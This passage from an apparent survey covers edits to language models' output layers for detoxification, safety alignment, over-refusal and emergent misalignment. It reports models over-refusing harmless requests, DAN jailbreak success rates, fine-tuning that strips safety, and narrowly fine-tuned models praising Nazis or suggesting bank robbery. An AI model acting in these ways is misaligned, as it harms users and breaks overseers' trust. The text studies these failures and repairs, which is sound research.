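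Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS, fitted to 500 pairs, with DPO, a standard way of fine-tuning on preferences, fitted to 2,000. In GPT-2 Medium, ProFS lowered toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8% and DPO lowered it to 36.4%. ProFS also did better on three of the other four models, though on OPT-6.7B it lowered toxicity only slightly, from 46.5% to 43.5%. Perplexity rose by less than 10% in every model except OPT-6.7B, where it fell.

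Without the second step, toxicity in GPT-2 Medium fell to 9.9%, but perplexity tripled and the model produced nonsense. Mislabelled pairs did little harm, even when half the labels were wrong. Swapping the labels in a pair only reverses the sign of the difference, so the decomposition finds the same directions.

Singh and colleagues tested ProFS, under its earlier name DeTox, alongside EigenShift and their own edit. Each cell gives toxicity in percent, followed by perplexity on Wikipedia text.

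| Model | No edit | EigenShift | Singh and colleagues | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.4 / 7.7 | 34.6 / 11.6 | 31.4 / 9.2 | 34.8 / 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.3 / 9.0 | 24.6 / 13.2 | 25.9 / 12.2 | 28.7 / 10.5 |
| GPT-J | 50.9 / 13.4 | 44.8 / 25.5 | 36.2 / 15.3 | 42.3 / 16.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3 / 30.0 | 54.9 / 30.0 | 53.9 / 30.2 | 24.5 / 33.5 |

On Mistral-7B, EigenShift and ProFS reduced toxicity equally, but EigenShift damaged fluency much more. It also lowered average accuracy on seven reasoning and knowledge tests from 69.6% to 66.3%, while accuracy with ProFS was 70.1%. On GPT-J, the edit by Singh and colleagues beat ProFS on toxicity and perplexity, so editing the output layer is not always a disadvantage.

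The choice of directions probably explains much of the difference between the two output-layer edits. Singh and colleagues use the gradient of a toxic token's log-probability with respect to h, which equals e_v − Σ P(u)e_u, the toxic token's row minus the probability-weighted average of all rows. The directions therefore come directly from the words to be suppressed.

The edit by Singh and colleagues may have failed on GPT-2 Medium because it weakens 1,024 directions, and this model's h has exactly 1,024 entries. If the directions cover the whole space, the edit just multiplies every logit by 0.9, which leaves the ranking of the words unchanged. This is a simpler explanation than the one Singh and colleagues suggest, which is that small models lack the capacity for their kind of edit. GPT-2 Medium may not need an inner-layer repair, since LM-Steer, which also works at the output layer, brought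 the probability of toxic text down to 0.059 on a GPT-2 model of the same size, though with less provocative prompts.

An edit to an inner layer could in principle affect quotation differently from abuse, because the nonlinear layers above it can respond differently to each. Uppaal and colleagues write on a web page about ProFS that edited models can still discuss harmful subjects in a suitable context. They support this with a few sample conversations but no measurements.

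## Safety training copied into the output layer

LM-Steer and EigenShift suppress one kind of language. Safety training changes much more, turning a *base model*, which is trained only to continue text, into an *aligned model* that answers questions helpfully and declines dangerous requests. If a new output layer can reproduce that change, the base model's frozen layers must already contain most of what aligned behavior requires.

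### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when it talks to people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. *LIMA* used 1,000, with varied prompts but a uniform style of response.

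In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an aligned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 questions. They then gave the base model each question along with the answer so far and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot".

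Counting tokens can understate a difference, though, because one wrong digit among a hundred tokens is enough to make a calculation wrong. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that style and format stopped improving much after about 100 training examples, while reasoning kept improving with more examples. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that, in a small model, a little fine-tuning taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

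### Training a new output layer to imitate an aligned model

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, turned the hypothesis into an experiment on the output layer. They froze a base model and trained only a matrix ΔW, which they added to its output weights W. For each position t in a text, the base model computes its final hidden state hₜ, and the edited model's probabilities for the next token are

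P = softmax((W + ΔW)hₜ)

The aligned model reads the same text and produces its own probabilities, Pₐ. Training minimises

Σₜ Σᵥ Pₐ(v) log(Pₐ(v) / P(v))

where the inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

The procedure retrains the last layer using the aligned model's probabilities in place of labels. Each gradient step changes token v's row of weights by a multiple of (Pₐ(v) − P(v))hₜ, where Pₐ and P are the aligned and edited models' probabilities and hₜ is the input to the last layer at position t. If the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 at the start of a refusal and the edited model gives it 0.1, the row for "I" moves towards hₜ, which makes "I" more likely in similar contexts.

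Chen and colleagues trained on about 3,100 questions from four datasets and tested on other questions from the same datasets. GSM contains school maths problems. ToxiGen contains neutral and toxic prompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the responses. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and a GPT model rated each response from 1 to 5, with 5 counting as harmful. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and an answer counted only if it was true and informative.

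| Model | Version | Maths correct (%) | Toxicity score | Harmful responses (%) | True and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Base | 3.7 | 0.77 | 66 | 34 |
| | New output layer | 14.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 66 |
| | Aligned | 23.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 68 |
| Llama 2 13B | Base | 6.6 | 0.85 | 80 | 23 |
| | New output layer | 22.6 | 0.00 | 0 | 55 |
| | Aligned | 32.4 | 0.00 | 0 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 22.4 | 0.86 | 92 | 33 |
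| | New output layer | 27.7 | 0.00 | 12 | 64 |
| | Aligned | 44.0 | 0.00 | 6 | 75 |
| Qwen 3B | Base | 63.8 | 0.81 | 29 | 40 |
| | New output layer | 67.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 65 |
| | Aligned | 72.3 | 0.00 | 0 | 74 |

With the new output layer, all four models matched their aligned versions on toxicity. Three also matched them on harmful requests, but Mistral still gave twice as many harmful responses as its aligned version. Maths improved much less. The edit recovered 62% of the aligned model's gain in the larger Llama model, 53% in the smaller one, 38% in Qwen and only about a quarter in Mistral.

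The edit recovered between two-thirds and nearly all of the gain in truthfulness. These figures are rough because the test had only 100 questions, so the gap between 66% and 68% for Llama 2 7B is two answers.

The toxicity test was probably too easy to separate the methods. Lin and colleagues had also developed URIAL, which changes no weights and instead uses a fixed prompt of instructions and three sample answers. It also lowered the toxicity score of both Llama models to 0.00, and it cut harmful responses to 7% and 5%. The new output layer did clearly better on truthfulness in the smaller model, where URIAL reached only 41%.

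Training on the *LIMA* examples instead raised Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful responses from 66% to 84%, perhaps because the model became more likely to follow instructions of any kind.

These results do not show that ordinary safety training works by changing the output layer. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compared the output layers of base and instruction-tuned models and found almost no difference in Gemma-2-2B but substantial changes in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a model like Gemma, training must work through other layers, and a new output layer would imitate its effect by a different mechanism.

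### Better format, same arithmetic

In one of the maths problems, a customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 per dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base Llama model added the three prices without multiplying them by the quantities and answered $203.

With the new output layer, the model began "To find the total cost" and correctly calculated the items one at a time as $204, $160 and $330, but then added them up to $894. The aligned model gave the correct total, $694.

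Chen and colleagues also compared the two original models at the point where the aligned model wrote the total. Given the same text so far, the base model scored 8 highest as the leading digit, while the aligned model scored 6 highest. New output weights could correct this only if a direction in the base model's h indicated the right digit, both here and in other sums. Raising the score of "6" in general would only cause mistakes elsewhere.

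The edited model also misread a problem in which a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a weekly total of 540 metres. It restated the problem neatly but left out "three times a week" and answered 180, as the base model had. Chen and colleagues conclude that the part of alignment an output layer cannot supply is the ability to reason and to combine information from different parts of a text.

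### How one word changes the rest

In an image classifier, the head makes one decision about one h. A language model runs once for every token, and each choice becomes part of the next input:

h₁ = f(prompt), h₂ = f(prompt, y₁), h₃ = f(prompt, y₁, y₂), and so on

Here f is the frozen network, and y₁ and y₂ are the tokens chosen so far. A new output layer doesn't change f, but if it changes y₁, it changes the input to f at every later step, so the frozen layers process a different text.

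The edit could improve maths because the opening leads the model to work step by step. Once the model has written "3 × $68 = $204", it can read 204 from the text in later steps. Before the edit, it tried to produce the total almost immediately. Mistakes carry forward in the same way, and after writing an incorrect $894, the edited model repeated it in its conclusion.

Supplying the first few words of a response can make a base model much safer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this on 330 harmful requests without changing any weights. Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time with no supplied opening and 2.1% of the time when the response began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the figures were 85.4% and 1.0%. Base models have already learned to continue a refusal with more refusal because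 that is a normal pattern in written language.

Suppose an edited output layer produced that opening for 98% of harmful requests, and the original layer then generated the rest of each response. With the Llama figures, the rate of harmful responses would be about 0.98 × 2.1% + 0.02 × 68.6% = 3.4%. Nearly all the improvement would come from the first six words or so.

Measurements by token position fit this account. In 100 test responses, Chen and colleagues found the largest differences between the base and aligned models' probabilities in roughly the first ten tokens. The new output layer reduced the KL divergence almost to zero at those positions but removed a smaller share of it later in the response.

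*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety training concentrates on the opening of a response, even though the training examples are complete refusals. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At the first word of a refusal, p is low and the push is strong. After a few words of refusal, the base model can predict much of the rest, so the push is weaker. The paper proves that if p is above 1 − ε at some position, the gradient of the model's probabilities there is at most a constant times √(2ε).

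In practice, p is far from 1. Lyu and colleagues measured it in two Llama models on 256 harmful requests with matching responses. It rose sharply after the opening of the response but levelled off at around 0.5, which they note is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are equally good. A value of 0.5 still leaves a sizeable push on later tokens, so the proof describes an extreme case.

Other kinds of safety training may be harder to copy. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The training's effect is spread over the whole assessment and is greatest near the decision. An output layer that imitated this model would have to reproduce both the assessment and the refusal. That task might resemble the maths problems more than the AdvBench requests.

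### Moving the edit to other models

The matrix ΔW works only with the model it was trained on, since another model's h has different entries and often a different length. Models in the same family usually share a vocabulary, however, so Chen and colleagues trained a second kind of edit that reads the base model's logits instead of h:

new logits = l + M·topk(l)

Here l is the list of original logits, topk sets all but the k highest to zero, and M is a trained matrix. The lower logits also carry information, but it is less consistent between models. In one test on the Llama models, performance after transfer improved as k rose to about 500, then declined.

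Training M to imitate the aligned Llama 2 7B and then attaching it to the base 13B model reduced harmful responses from 80% to 0%. Correct maths answers rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, and true and informative answers rose from 23% to 55%. The 13B model thus gained most of the improvement it had gained from its own new output layer, without an aligned 13B model to imitate.

Adding M also restored most of the safety that a model had lost in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an aligned model on even a few apparently harmless examples can undo its safety training. One such dataset raised the aligned Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 96%. Adding M lowered that rate to 8%, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 46.6% to 45.6%. With the URIAL prompt instead, the rate of harmful responses was still 93%.

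Chen and colleagues describe this as recovering 88% of the alignment effect, but the fall from 96% to 8% is 88 percentage points, which is 92% of the damage. When milder fine-tuning on a general set of instructions raised harmful responses to 20%, their edit reduced them to 5%.

These are not quite edits to the final linear layer. If M were applied to all the logits, it would be equivalent to replacing W with W + MW. But M is applied only to the top k logits, and which logits those are depends on the input, so the output is no longer a linear function of h. M is also large. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a full matrix from logits to logits has about a billion entries, nearly eight times as many as ΔW.

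### How much the safety result proves

For Llama 2 7B, ΔW has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million. That is only 2% of the model, but a lot to fit with about 3,100 questions. Because h has more entries (4,096) than there are questions, the layer could have memorised whether to begin each training response with a refusal.

The model also refused 100 AdvBench requests that it had not seen in training, so it did more than memorise. But these requests came from the same collection as the 421 used for training. Even for requests of this kind, zero harmful responses out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

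The requests were also direct. Chen and colleagues did not test *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, for example by disguising a harmful request. They also did not measure *over-refusal*, where a model declines a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. A layer that began every response with "I cannot" would pass the AdvBench test. The maths and truthfulness scores rule out that extreme if the same layer produced all the results, but those questions look nothing like harmful requests, so the scores don't show whether the layer refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

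A more basic restriction is that the method needs a model that has already had safety training to copy. At every position, that model supplies a probability for each of the 32,000 tokens, which is far more guidance than a "refuse" or "answer" label. The experiment does show that an output layer can hold much of the visible effect of safety training.

### Correcting over-refusal with a head edit

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, tested over-refusal with an edit that needs neither an aligned model to imitate nor any gradient training. For each prompt, they take one desirable response and one undesirable response, and subtract a summary of the final hidden states for the first from that for the second. They centre these differences and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions along which they vary most. If V contains those directions as columns, the edited output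 weights are

W' = W(I − αVVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and α is the strength. This is the projection from earlier sections, except that HeadEdit applies it only at chosen positions in the response and uses the original weights everywhere else.

The test combined harmless requests that models tend to refuse with unsafe requests that they should refuse. Qwen3-4B went from answering 57.3% of the harmless requests to answering 72.2%. Its overall accuracy, which also counts correct refusals, rose from 60.6% to 71.6%. Accuracy improved by 4.6 points on a Gemma model and 1.8 points on a Llama model.

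Overall accuracy matters because a model can answer more harmless requests simply by refusing fewer requests of every kind, including harmful ones. On the Llama model, a competing method that shifts hidden states inside the network raised the share of harmless requests answered from 90.8% to 99.3%, but overall accuracy rose only from 85.1% to 85.2%.

HeadEdit also made Qwen3-4B less likely to give in when a user disputed a correct answer, raising factual accuracy from 37.8% to 47.1%. The user was wrong in every case, so the test cannot show whether the edited model still accepts valid corrections.

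### Rank-one safety injection

A repair that works throughout the network gives a useful comparison, because its developers measured both jailbreaks and compliance with harmless requests. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call their method rank-one safety injection. From the hidden states at one layer for 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, they estimate a safety direction s, the usual difference of means, which points from the harmless prompts towards the harmful ones. They then edit every matrix W that adds its output to the network's running hidden state:

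W' = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input k, the edit adds α(w̄·k)s to the matrix's output, which pushes the hidden state along the safety direction. The factor w̄·k is the average of the entries in the original output Wk. The formula doesn't tie this average to whether a request is harmful, and if the average is negative, the edit pushes the state in the opposite direction. However, later layers can respond differently to the push depending on the context, which a fixed change to the output layer can't do.

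The table shows results in percent before and after the edit. The Dolphin models are "uncensored", meaning their developers fine-tuned them to ignore safety restrictions. The last column covers a set of jailbreak prompts called DAN.

| Model | Direct harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 52.0 → 15.3 |
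| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 40.3 → 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 36.0 → 7.0 |
| Dolphin-Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0 → 86.0 | 100.0 → 99.6 | 90.3 → 44.0 |
| Dolphin-Llama3.1-8B | 65.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 90.3 → 82.3 |

Tests that use only direct requests can miss a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, as the last row shows. After the edit, Dolphin-Llama3.1-8B refused every direct request, but more than four in five jailbreaks still worked. Chen and colleagues' edited models could have a similar weakness.

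The other models improved on both tests, usually with minor side effects. However, the smallest Qwen model began to refuse about 7% more harmless requests. These requests were ordinary instructions, so the increase could be larger for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Rank-one safety injection doesn't copy from another model, but it needs a model that already reacts differently to harmful requests. For the Dolphin models, Abu Shairah and colleagues had to add an instruction to refuse harmful requests while they estimated s, then removed the instruction. When they estimated s without the instruction, the edit made three of the four models less likely to refuse.

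### Measuring superficiality by program length

Chen and colleagues call knowledge superficial if a new output layer can supply it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that there is no reason to draw the line at linear changes. They propose measuring how much information is needed to adapt a model. The complexity of a task T at performance level δ, given a model with weights θ, is

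C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many tasks, access to a pretrained model reduces the program needed from very long to short.

Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so researchers looked for short programs that work. Each consists of a Python script and any compressed prompts, training examples or new weights it uses. Unaided, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the GSM maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a paragraph of text, brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2%, and a program of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%.

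The definition includes a performance level, so it can accommodate the objection that reasoning keeps improving with more examples. A short program may be enough for good performance, while the last few points of performance require a much longer one.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried Chen and colleagues' approach of training only the output layer, using Olmo3-7B. On maths, it gave neither a short program nor high accuracy, and results were similar on translation and instruction-following. They count 16 bits per trained weight. By that measure, ΔW for Llama 2 7B is 262 megabytes, more than 1,700 times the size of the 151-kilobyte program.

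An edit to the output layer can be smaller than that. HeadEdit reuses the original W, so it stores only a few directions and a strength. With an h of 4,096 entries, eight directions would take about 66 kilobytes. Such an edit is much more restricted than ΔW, and it would not give the model the arithmetic it lacks.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure the complexity of safety, which would depend heavily on how the task is defined. If the task is only to avoid harmful responses, a program that begins every response with "I apologize, but I cannot" is extremely short and, judging by the results from Qi and colleagues, almost good enough, but it would also refuse every harmless request. If the model must also answer harmless requests and resist jailbreaks, the program would need to be longer, and nobody has yet shown how much of that behavior an output layer could provide.

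## Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model would then praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

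An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, by this measure, GPT-4o misbehaved in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions but only 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate also depends on the model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

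Most of the misbehaviour disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hand over such code without a warning.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model may still refuse direct harmful requests. Chen and colleagues trained output layers to imitate aligned models, but these layers succeeded mainly at refusing such requests, so the results are weak evidence about whether editing the final layer can repair emergent misalignment.

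### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen after fine-tuning on bad advice. They added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's middle-layer hidden state at every token, and kept the ten features that most strongly caused misbehaviour. Subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models' hidden states reduced their misbehaviour. In both cases, they limited the strength of the change so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

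The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad character lowers the training loss by making insecure code or wrong advice more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

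Further fine-tuning reversed the effect quickly. After 35 training steps, each with four examples of secure code, only 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5%.

The repair may be less complete than those figures suggest. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard questions but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the insecure-code training, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. Mixing harmless data with the insecure code had a similar result. A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, and 25.0% of the time when asked to use the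 Python format.

### Rank-one adapters and a shared direction

Many of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition, or adapter, for some of its weight matrices. A rank-one adapter, the smallest kind, always pushes a matrix's output in the same direction, and only the amount depends on the input, as in Santurkar and colleagues' edit for snowy roads.

Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single adapter on one matrix can produce emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team also found that models with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time.

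Larger adapters can cause less misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 10.4% of its answers were misaligned with a rank-one adapter, 5.1% with rank 32, 1.3% with rank 64 and about 0.3% when they trained all the weights. They suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens an existing persona instead. But the pattern did not appear in smaller Qwen models, and training all the weights on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers.

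In another 2025 paper, Soligo and colleagues subtracted the mean activations for aligned answers from the mean activations for misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to a well-behaved model's activations made it misbehave, and removing the direction from the activations of several differently trained models made them behave better.

It is less clear how much of this direction different fine-tunes share. Nadaf compared three Qwen2.5-14B models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, respectively. The changes in their hidden states had a similarity of 0.90 (1 means identical), compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap in Qwen2.5-32B after whitening the hidden states, which reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Code and medicine were the most similar pair after whitening, with a cosine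 of 0.27, but removing the code direction did not repair the medical model. A direction estimated from one misaligned model may therefore be useless for repairing another.

### Removing the direction from inner layers

Removing a model's own direction works better, though the results depend on where and when researchers do it. In the medical model, Drake and Eberstadt lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8% by removing the direction in one band of layers. Removing it at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made more answers incoherent. Since incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, some of the further drop may reflect damage to the model rather than better alignment. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22%.

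Nadaf removed a four-dimensional persona subspace at layers 18, 24 and 30 of a 48-layer model. Removing it while a fine-tuned model generated text eliminated 36% of the model's misaligned answers (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Removing it throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. However, the model then also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the intervention may have stopped it from representing a bad adviser of any kind.

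Pushing a model away from the direction during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found that doing this while training a seven-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7%. They think training compensated for the push by strengthening the persona further.

### Restoring attention heads

Some repairs copy parts of the original model's computation back into the fine-tuned one. They act on *attention heads*, units inside each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. (Despite the name, these have nothing to do with the final linear layer.)

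Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ranked the attention heads of three fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B models by how far each one moved the hidden state towards misalignment. They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads in each model with those of the original model on the same text. The selected heads were all between layers 17 and 22 of 36, and three were the same in every model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. For the last column, they replaced randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

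| Fine-tuned on | No repair | Top five replaced | Random five replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The answers did not become less coherent, but more than half of the misbehaviour remained in the medical model. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

In a 2026 forum post, a researcher compared a larger repair of this kind with several simpler ones on a Qwen2.5-7B model that gave bad medical advice. The larger repair replaced the outputs of 17 attention heads with those from the original model. A search over 1,008 parts of the network had selected these heads, all in layers 12 to 19 of 28. A language model rated the answers to 36 held-out questions without knowing which repair had produced each answer.

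| Repair | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Outputs of 17 attention heads pasted in | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Single direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Prompt asking for safe answers | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |

The pasted outputs brought the model close to the original, but removing a direction gave no more safe answers than a prompt did. The method also helped a Llama model, raising its safe answers from 3 out of 30 to 19. Its original version gave 24.

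This is a small, exploratory test, with one training run per model and no human experts among the judges. All 36 questions were medical, so the test measured how well each repair removed the behaviour the fine-tuning had taught, but not how well it stopped that behaviour from spreading to other subjects. The repair also requires running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one, and anyone who can do that could use the original alone unless the fine-tuning added something worth keeping.

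### Why the final hidden state is different

These repairs all act well below the output layer. To see why this matters, consider how a language model builds up its hidden state. Each layer reads the current state and adds something to it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

Removing a direction p from hₗ changes the input to every later layer. Removing it at every layer also stops later layers from adding it back. Removing it only from the final hidden state deletes the persona signal itself but can't change the earlier calculations for the next word, so whatever later layers computed from the signal remains.

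Wang and colleagues give an example that shows the difference. Asked for ways to make money quickly, the ordinary GPT-4o suggested freelance work, while a version trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Suppose p is 1 when the bad persona is active, m is 1 when the user wants money quickly, and a late layer computes

r = max(0, p + m − 1)

so that r is 1 only when both are. Let the logit for "Rob" be p + 4r and the logit for "Freelance" be 3m. In the misaligned model, p, m and r are all 1, and "Rob" wins by 5 to 3. Removing p from the final hidden state lowers the logit for "Rob" to 4, which still wins. Removing p before the late layer makes r zero, and "Freelance" wins by 3 to 0.

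An edit to the output layer could remove r as well. In a real model, though, r would probably have other uses, such as summarising the plot of a heist film. There may also be many directions like r, one for each kind of bad answer.

The tokens associated with each persona feature support this account. Wang and colleagues list the tokens whose output-layer vectors are closest in direction to each feature. These include "killing", "executions" and "assault" for the toxic persona, and "align", "preferably" and "mission" for a feature that responds to sarcastic bad advice. Making the second group of words less likely would hardly improve anyone's advice, so the sarcasm feature must affect the output mainly through later layers. The comparison is only approximate, because these directions come from the middle layer and the same persona may have a different direction at the final layer.

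*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also found the clearest changes in the middle of the network, where fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. In later layers, most of the affected features concerned the structure of the output.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) come closest to testing the last layer in *BLOCK-EM*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice, with a penalty whenever training pushed any of 20 selected features further towards misalignment than in the original model. Applying the penalty at layer 20 of 32 cut misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 avoided most of the incoherence and still cut misalignment from 38% to 3%.

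Selecting features at layer 32 and applying the penalty there worked much less well. This is suggestive, but the autoencoder for that layer came from a different version of the model, which may have weakened the result. The experiment also trained the layers below, and it doesn't show whether a new output layer could correct them afterwards.

In another experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, misalignment returned with longer training despite the penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 hidden state for each generated token with the original model's, without changing anything above that layer. This helps locate the fault, because the upper layers and the output layer produced good answers when given a good hidden state.

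In some of these models, the output layer cannot be the source of the misbehaviour because fine-tuning did not change it. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, added adapters only to the attention and feed-forward layers. Restoring the original output layer would therefore have no effect, and a new one would have to compensate for a fault in other layers.

### What a test of the output layer would have to measure

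There seems to be no published experiment that edits only the output layer of an emergently misaligned model, and the result is hard to predict. In the forum post, the fine-tuned and original models had the same most likely token 83% of the time on non-medical questions. Lin and colleagues found less agreement between a base model and its aligned version, and a new output layer can partly close that gap. If a new output layer changed the first word of a misaligned model's answer from "Rob" to "Freelance", the rest of the answer might change to match.

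Bad advice may be harder to correct than a bad opening. With the 17 attention heads restored, the medical model based a child's dose on the child's weight instead of recommending a flat 500 mg. An output layer could make the same correction only if h contained the right dose in a form that a linear layer could use. Detecting a bad answer in h with a linear probe, as researchers do for deception, would not supply a better one.

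The obvious experiment is to apply Chen and colleagues' method to a misaligned model, using the model before fine-tuning as the one to imitate. A simpler version would only project the misalignment direction out of the final hidden state. Researchers would need to compare both with the same projection at a middle layer and at every layer, and with projecting out random directions.

The main measure should be the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions that were not used to fit the weights, with incoherent answers counted separately. Logits alone could mislead, because an edit to the output layer acts directly on them and could easily improve a logit score without improving what the model writes. In the forum post, adding a misalignment direction to the original medical model reduced its preference for safe multiple-choice answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2, but 9 of its 15 written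 answers were still safe, compared with 14 before.

The test would also need prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, since Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehaviour can persist on such prompts after it has disappeared on others. It could also check whether the edit merely hides the fault. Nadaf tried to remove the persona subspace by editing weights inside a model, then added the persona direction back to its hidden states, and misalignment reappeared at the same dose as in the unedited model. An output-layer edit would also leave the persona in the hidden states, so later fine-tuning or an unusual prompt might bring it out again.

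Finally, the edited model would have to keep any useful skill the fine-tuning was meant to teach, and still be able to write a villain's dialogue or explain why a dose is dangerous. If it failed at these, the new output layer would have blocked certain words without suppressing the persona.

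## Making a model forget by changing its last layer

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. One motive is privacy. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, start from the legal "right to be forgotten" and ask what should happen when someone withdraws permission to use data that a model has already learned from. Other motives are copyright, faulty data and safety. A developer might want a language model to forget how to make a weapon.

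Researchers often test unlearning on whole classes, because class labels make success easy to measure. For example, the model should stop recognising aeroplanes but still recognise everything else. *Forget accuracy* is its accuracy on test images of the forgotten class, and *retain accuracy* is its accuracy on the other classes. A good method should bring forget accuracy to zero, keep retain accuracy high and run quickly. The standard baseline is a model trained from scratch without the class, which has a forget accuracy of zero because it never learned to predict that class.

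### BiasShift

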